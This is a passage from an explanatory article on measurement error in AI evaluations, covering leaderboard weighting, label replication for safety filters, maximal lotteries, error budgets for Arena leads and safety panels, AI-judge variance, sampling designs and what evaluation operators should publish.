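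Prolific found much larger differences between styles of judging. A model's share of wins could change by 25 to 40 percentage points between, for example, votes in which it was better at everything and votes that were decided by one quality. These styles can't be used to weight votes yet, because Prolific works them out from the ratings themselves and nobody knows how common they are in the population. The company plans to give participants psychological questionnaires to see whether it can predict their style before they vote.

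### What HUMAINE leaves unweighted

HUMAINE's published method doesn't weight by gender, education, social class or familiarity with AI. All the participants had joined an online platform for paid studies. A 70-year-old who joins one is probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age, and may want different things from an AI model. Giving such participants more weight would not make them typical, just as giving more weight to the Republicans who answered polls in 2020 did not add the views of those who refused.

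The prompts are also unweighted, and only 2.4% of conversations asked for technical help. The ranking may therefore suit a general audience better than a software company. A researcher could weight conversations by type of task, but would first need to know how often people use AI for each type.

Population weights also determine which population the estimate describes. Petrova and colleagues say they weighted to census data, which represents all residents, including those who never use AI. A company that cares about current users would need weights based on the makeup of that group. Neither country's census asks about political affiliation, so the political weights must come from another source.

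### Copying labels from underrepresented raters

Developers can apply post-stratification to the labels that train safety filters. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies labels from underrepresented raters until the groups' proportions match those of the target population.

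Suppose a population is half type A people, who rarely find posts offensive, and half type B people, who often do. A post has six labels from type A raters and three from type B raters. The weights are 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for type A and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for type B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives weights of 1 and 2, so the developer adds one copy of each type B label.

The same procedure could change a safety panel's verdict. Suppose one type A rater and all three type B raters call an answer unsafe. Four of the nine original votes are then "unsafe", so the answer passes under a majority rule. After copying, seven of the 12 votes are "unsafe", so it fails. The copies add no new opinions, though. By the formula for effective sample size, the 12 labels are equivalent to 12² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 8 independent labels, one fewer than the nine originally collected.

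Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets with two types of simulated raters. They lowered type A raters' chance of marking a tweet as offensive by 5 to 30 percentage points and raised type B raters' chance by the same amount. They then trained the language model RoBERTa on balanced, unbalanced and corrected labels. Unbalanced labels moved its predicted probabilities away from the share of people who would find each tweet offensive, and this error grew with the difference between the rater types. PAIR removed almost all of it. The balance of raters made little difference to the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy that depends only on the final yes-or-no verdicts.

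PAIR gave no clear improvement for hate speech, perhaps because only about 17% of the labels were positive. It did help on difficult tweets that 40% to 60% of raters had marked as hate speech. The simulation favored the method by giving type B raters in the sample the same views as type B people in the population. The 2020 polls suggest that this may not hold for real groups.

### Maximal lotteries

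Weighting still produces one ranking for the whole population, even if different groups prefer different models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines an alternative from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. A maximal lottery gives each AI model a probability instead of a rank, so that a model drawn at random from the lottery wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any opponent. Unlike a Bradley-Terry ranking, it can handle cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Adding an exact copy of a model doesn't change the other models' probabilities.

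In one of the paper's examples, two groups of users compare three models, and every win within a group is by 80% to 20%. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes in every matchup, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 overall, and the lottery gives model 1 a probability of 100%. If their share falls to 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery gives each of them about 49.5% and model 2 the remaining 1%. An error of two percentage points in the population weights can therefore cut a model's probability by about half.

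To avoid this, Khalaf and colleagues developed robust lotteries, which maximize the worst-case win rate across a range of possible group weights. If any mix of the two groups is possible, the robust lottery in this example picks model 1 with probability two-thirds and model 2 with probability one-third. This lottery wins at least 40% of comparisons in either group against any single opponent, whereas model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. The drawback is that English speakers would get their favorite model only two-thirds of the time.

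The researchers applied the method to public LMArena votes, grouped by the language of the prompt. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen language groups disagreed about the winner 42% to 47% of the time. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its probability among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, which raised the win rate in the worst-served language group and modestly lowered it in the best-served one.

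A company could use these probabilities to decide which models to offer its users, but they don't give the single ranking that most leaderboard readers expect. The method also protects only groups that the data identify. The LMArena data include each prompt's language but not the voter's age, so a robust lottery based on them can't protect older users whose tastes differ from those of younger people writing in the same language.

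## Adding the errors up

An error budget lists the size of each source of error in the same unit and combines them into a mean squared error. Some sizes come from data, and others have to be assumptions, which readers can replace with their own. The total shows how large one model's lead over another must be to be meaningful, and the separate entries show where more money or better methods would help.

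### A budget for two leads

Arena's text table of November 22, 2026 had Claude Fable 5 at 1504 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1502, a lead of two points. It had Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1498, a lead of roughly 30. Leads of 2 and 30 points mean that the stronger model should win 50.3% and 54.3% of decisive votes. The budget for each lead has four entries:

- **Sampling.** The published margins are ±4 for Claude Fable 5 and ±10 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Assume ±5 for each opponent. The margin for the first gap is then √(4² + 5²), or 6.4 points. Dividing by 1.96 and squaring gives a variance of 10.7.
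- **Voter clustering.** Assume a design effect of 1.8, which adds 80% to the sampling variance.
- **Selection.** Assume a bias of one percentage point, or 7 Elo points. This would arise if people who prefer one model were about 4% more likely to vote than people who prefer the other.
- **Style.** Assume that 5 points of bias remain after style control. In 2024, one standard deviation of extra length was worth about 43 points on Arena. A quarter of that difference, half corrected, would leave about five.

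Together the two biases contribute (7 + 5)² = 144 if both favor the leader and (7 − 5)² = 4 if they are in opposite directions. The table uses the average, 74, which equals 7² + 5².

| Source (squared Elo points) | Two-point lead | 30-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 10.7 | 32.5 |
| Voter clustering | 8.5 | 26.0 |
| Selection bias | 49 | 49 |
| Style bias | 25 | 25 |
| Mean squared error | 93 | 133 |
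| Typical error (square root), in Elo points | 9.7 | 11.5 |

The two-point lead could easily be due to error, since the typical error is almost five times as large. The biases may be smaller between two closely related models, but sampling and clustering alone would give a typical error of 4.4 points. These errors are unlikely to explain the 30-point lead. Even if both biases favor the leader, it would still be 18 points ahead after correcting for them, with a margin of ±15.

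The typical error depends most on the assumed size of the selection bias. Doubling that bias raises the typical error for the 30-point lead from 11.5 to 16.7 points, compared with 14.4 for doubling the style bias and 13.8 for doubling the design effect. Collecting ten times as many votes would reduce the typical error for the two-point lead only from 9.7 to 8.7 points.

Nobody knows the true selection bias, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to create the whole lead between two equally popular models. The two-point lead would require people who prefer the leader to be only 1.2% more likely to vote, and the 30-point lead would require them to be 19% more likely.

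A budget can also show whether weighting is worthwhile. Suppose weighting removes all the selection bias but doubles the variance. The mean squared error falls from 93 to 63 for the two-point lead but rises from 133 to 142 for the 30-point lead, because Gemini 4 Carbon has so few votes that doubling the variance adds more error than removing the bias takes away.

Dishonest votes are hard to include in the total error because their number is unknown. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) instead calculates how many forged votes a model's lead is guaranteed to withstand. In Arena's 2024 log, that number was 345 for GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo and about 2,000 for some clearly separated pairs. The method could not give a guarantee for the closest pairs.

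An operator could measure some of the entries that outsiders have to assume. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for AI agents that accounts for repeated votes from one person when it calculates its margins of error. The arena also assigns a random fraction of battles to three people instead of one, which would show how often people disagree about the same pair of results.

### A budget for a safety panel

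Suppose every rater on a safety panel labels every answer. Each label then depends on how harmful the answer seems to people in general, how strict the rater is, and a remainder that includes the rater's reaction to that particular answer. With N answers and R raters, the variance of the panel's overall "unsafe" rate is:

variance = item variance / N + rater variance / R + residual variance / (N × R)

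More answers shrink the first and last terms but not the middle one, because the same people label the extra answers.

Suppose raters call 30% of answers unsafe on average, with an item variance of 0.04, a rater variance of 0.02 and a residual variance of 0.15. The standard deviation between raters is then 14 percentage points, so a fairly strict rater calls 44% of the answers unsafe and a fairly lenient one 16%.

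| Raters | Answers | Labels | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2.1 |

With five raters, going from 100 answers to 10,000 costs a hundred times as much and barely reduces the error. The error can't fall below √(0.02 / 5), or 6.3 points, however many answers they label. If 50 people label 100 answers each, their 5,000 labels give less than half the error of 5,000 labels from five people. The ratio of answers to raters should equal the ratio of item variance to rater variance, here two to one, so the 50-person split is the best one if every label costs the same, though recruiting and training 50 people would cost extra.

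Balancing the panel by demographic traits would hardly change this calculation. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), adding demographics to statistical models of safety and related ratings reduced the variance between raters by about 5% on average. In the example, that would lower the five-rater limit from 6.3 points to 6.2. The better reason to balance a panel is to avoid bias against groups it would otherwise miss.

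When one panel rates two models, a rater's general strictness affects both and cancels out of the comparison. But some raters may be harsher on one model than on the other, and this difference averages out only with more raters. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight AI models summarised 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5. The usual analysis found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. An analysis that treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters found no significant differences. Claude 3 Haiku came first when the researchers left out one rater and last when they left out another.

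Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 may be too few, because they appear to treat all the observed spread in average scores as real differences between the models, although disagreement among three raters could by itself produce a spread at least that wide.

Ignoring that the same people rated many items also makes results look more certain than they are. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled human ratings to simulate comparisons between a model that matched the raters and a slightly worse one. In a collection of comments rated for toxicity, one comparison seemed to need 500 labels, but it needed 2,500 once the simulation accounted for the same people having rated whole batches of comments.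 For one measure on the DICES safety conversations, the same adjustment changed the best design for 1,000 labels from 40 raters per conversation to 100.

### Total Evaluation Error

These calculations need estimates of the variances, which a small pilot can supply. The Total Evaluation Error method in Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* combines total survey error with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains that this theory treats the items and judges in a test as samples from all those the tester might have used. The pilot estimates how much each source contributes to the variance, and a design study then puts these estimates into a formula like the one above to predict the error of untried designs.

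Messing's safety test used three AI systems as judges and no human raters. Overall differences between the judges, such as one being stricter than another, made up 43.8% of the variance. Disagreement over particular items made up 16.7%, and the wording of the judges' instructions made up less than 0.5%. In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so a published margin of ±2 points should have been between about ±4 and ±7.

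Adding judges would reduce the largest part of the error. Scoring more items would leave that part unchanged, and rewording the instructions would achieve almost nothing. The design study compared 360 designs and projected that one costing nine times as much would cut the standard error by 49%. That is a poor return compared with the two-thirds cut expected from nine times as many independent measurements, but spending the same money on more items for a single judge would not reduce the error from differences between judges at all.

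*CyclicJudge* (2026), another study of AI judges, shows how averaging changes which source of variance matters. On the 80 questions of MT-Bench, differences between questions were the largest source of variance in single scores. But overall differences between judges accounted for over 94% of the variance in the final benchmark score, because that score averaged over all the questions but used only one judge.

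Messing also compared the AI judges' verdicts on Arena battles with the human votes. When the judges scored each answer on a five-point scale, averaging over all the judges and wordings raised agreement with the voters from 67.0% to 72.5%. When they picked a winner directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%. Averaging also reduces how much a company can gain by luck from testing 27 variants and publishing the best. With 3,464 votes per model, the projected gain is 10 Elo points under human voting, 41 under a single AI judge and 7 under the averaged judges.

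The percentages should not be applied to human panels, because three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges differ, and people may also change their minds from day to day. A safety team could still use the same procedure, for example by having 20 raters label 50 answers and estimating the variances before deciding how many people to hire for the full evaluation.

### Choosing answers for human labels

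Automatic scores can also help developers decide which answers to have people label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using answers that people had already labelled. They hid the labels, revealed about a quarter, and checked how closely different methods estimated the average of all the labels.

An AI judge's scores can improve how answers are sampled for human rating. Suppose the judge gives half of the answers high scores and half low ones, and people approve of 90% of the high-scoring answers and 10% of the low-scoring ones. A simple random sample of 100 answers has a standard error of 5 percentage points, partly because it may contain too many answers from one half. Randomly sampling 50 from each half reduces the error to 3 points. The estimate still uses only human labels, so a bad AI judge makes the method less useful but does not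 bias the estimate.

Researchers can also use automatic scores to correct the estimate afterwards. If the sampled answers have higher scores than the rest, the correction lowers the average human rating a little.

Most of the gain in the study came from sampling. Dividing the answers into ten groups by score reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% in tests of human preference and more than halved it for at least ten of 19 question-answering systems. After that, even the best fixed linear correction removed only another 1.00% to 5.27%. The correction reduced the error in the preference tests by 5% to 38% when it was used without the ten groups. The two methods draw on the same information, so each adds little once the other has been applied.

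A more ambitious approach collects extra labels where people seem likely to disagree. Across the 19 systems, its effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In one bad case, the automatic scores indicated that a group of answers was almost certainly good, so the method cut that group's human labels from 25 to 5. People had approved of only 77% of the group.

Reducing the error in each system's estimate does not guarantee a better choice between systems. With 250 labels per system, unequal allocation improved the estimates for 13 of the 19 systems but identified the best system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups and adding complications only if they improve the result the evaluator needs.

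Better sampling of answers reduces only the item variance. In the safety example with five raters and 100 answers, halving the item variance would lower the standard error from 6.9 to 6.7 points. The same reduction would help far more in a study with many raters and few answers.

### Biases without an outside benchmark

Repeating an evaluation doesn't reveal a bias that every repetition shares. Messing notes that a toxicity test without coded hate speech would give precise but incomplete results. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a GPT-4 judge favored models from its own provider. Three judges from that provider might all have done the same.

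Measuring such a bias requires an outside benchmark. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) used the official results of the 2024 presidential election. The poll's 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate of Donald Trump's vote share about as accurate as a random sample of 19 would give. Its 88 respondents in Wyoming were equivalent to a random sample of about 17, so having 48 times as many respondents in Texas added almost no accuracy.

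Leaderboards and safety panels have no equivalent of election results to check against, and an error budget can't supply one. The 7-point selection bias in the first budget will remain an assumption however many votes Arena collects. A random sample of AI users could serve as a partial benchmark, though some of those invited would decline. If about 600 people each compared the same pair of models once, the margin of error would be ±4 percentage points, just enough to detect a selection bias that could create a 30-point lead. Detecting a bias of one percentage point would take about 9,600 such comparisons.

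### What an evaluation must publish

Outsiders can build an error budget only if the evaluation's operator publishes the necessary data.

| What to publish | What it lets others estimate |
|---|---|
| The target population, prompts, models and dates | The estimand, which defines every bias |
| Each vote or label, with its time and a lasting anonymous code for the person | Clustering, rater variance and changes within one person |
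| Battles without a vote, and raters who declined or quit | Nonresponse |
| Participants' known traits, the weights and the source of the population figures | Differences from the target population, and the variance that weighting adds |
| The exact question and guidelines, and each answer's length, formatting and position | Style effects and other measurement error |
| Some items judged twice by the same person, and some by several people | Inconsistency and disagreement |
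| The number of votes that each filter removes, and the rules for ties and split labels | Processing error |
| The number of variants tested, and all withdrawn scores | The gain from publishing only the best |
| A dated list of changes, with old scores recalculated | Whether a change in score reflects a new method |

Arena has published some of this, including the coded voter identifiers in its 2024 log. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) had to treat every vote as coming from a different person, because its Arena data included the time, language and type of task but no voter identifier. Pandita and colleagues note that ordinary rating datasets usually lack lasting identifiers too. Arena also keeps a dated list of changes. When it redefined one of its scores for AI agents in autumn 2026, it promised to publish past scores under the new definition.

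Lasting identifiers pose a privacy risk because they link all of one person's prompts, which may mention illness or confidential work. An operator can reduce the risk by releasing the identifiers without the text of the prompts, as Arena did in 2024. If that still reveals too much, the operator can resample voters itself, keeping each voter's votes together, and publish the margins of error.
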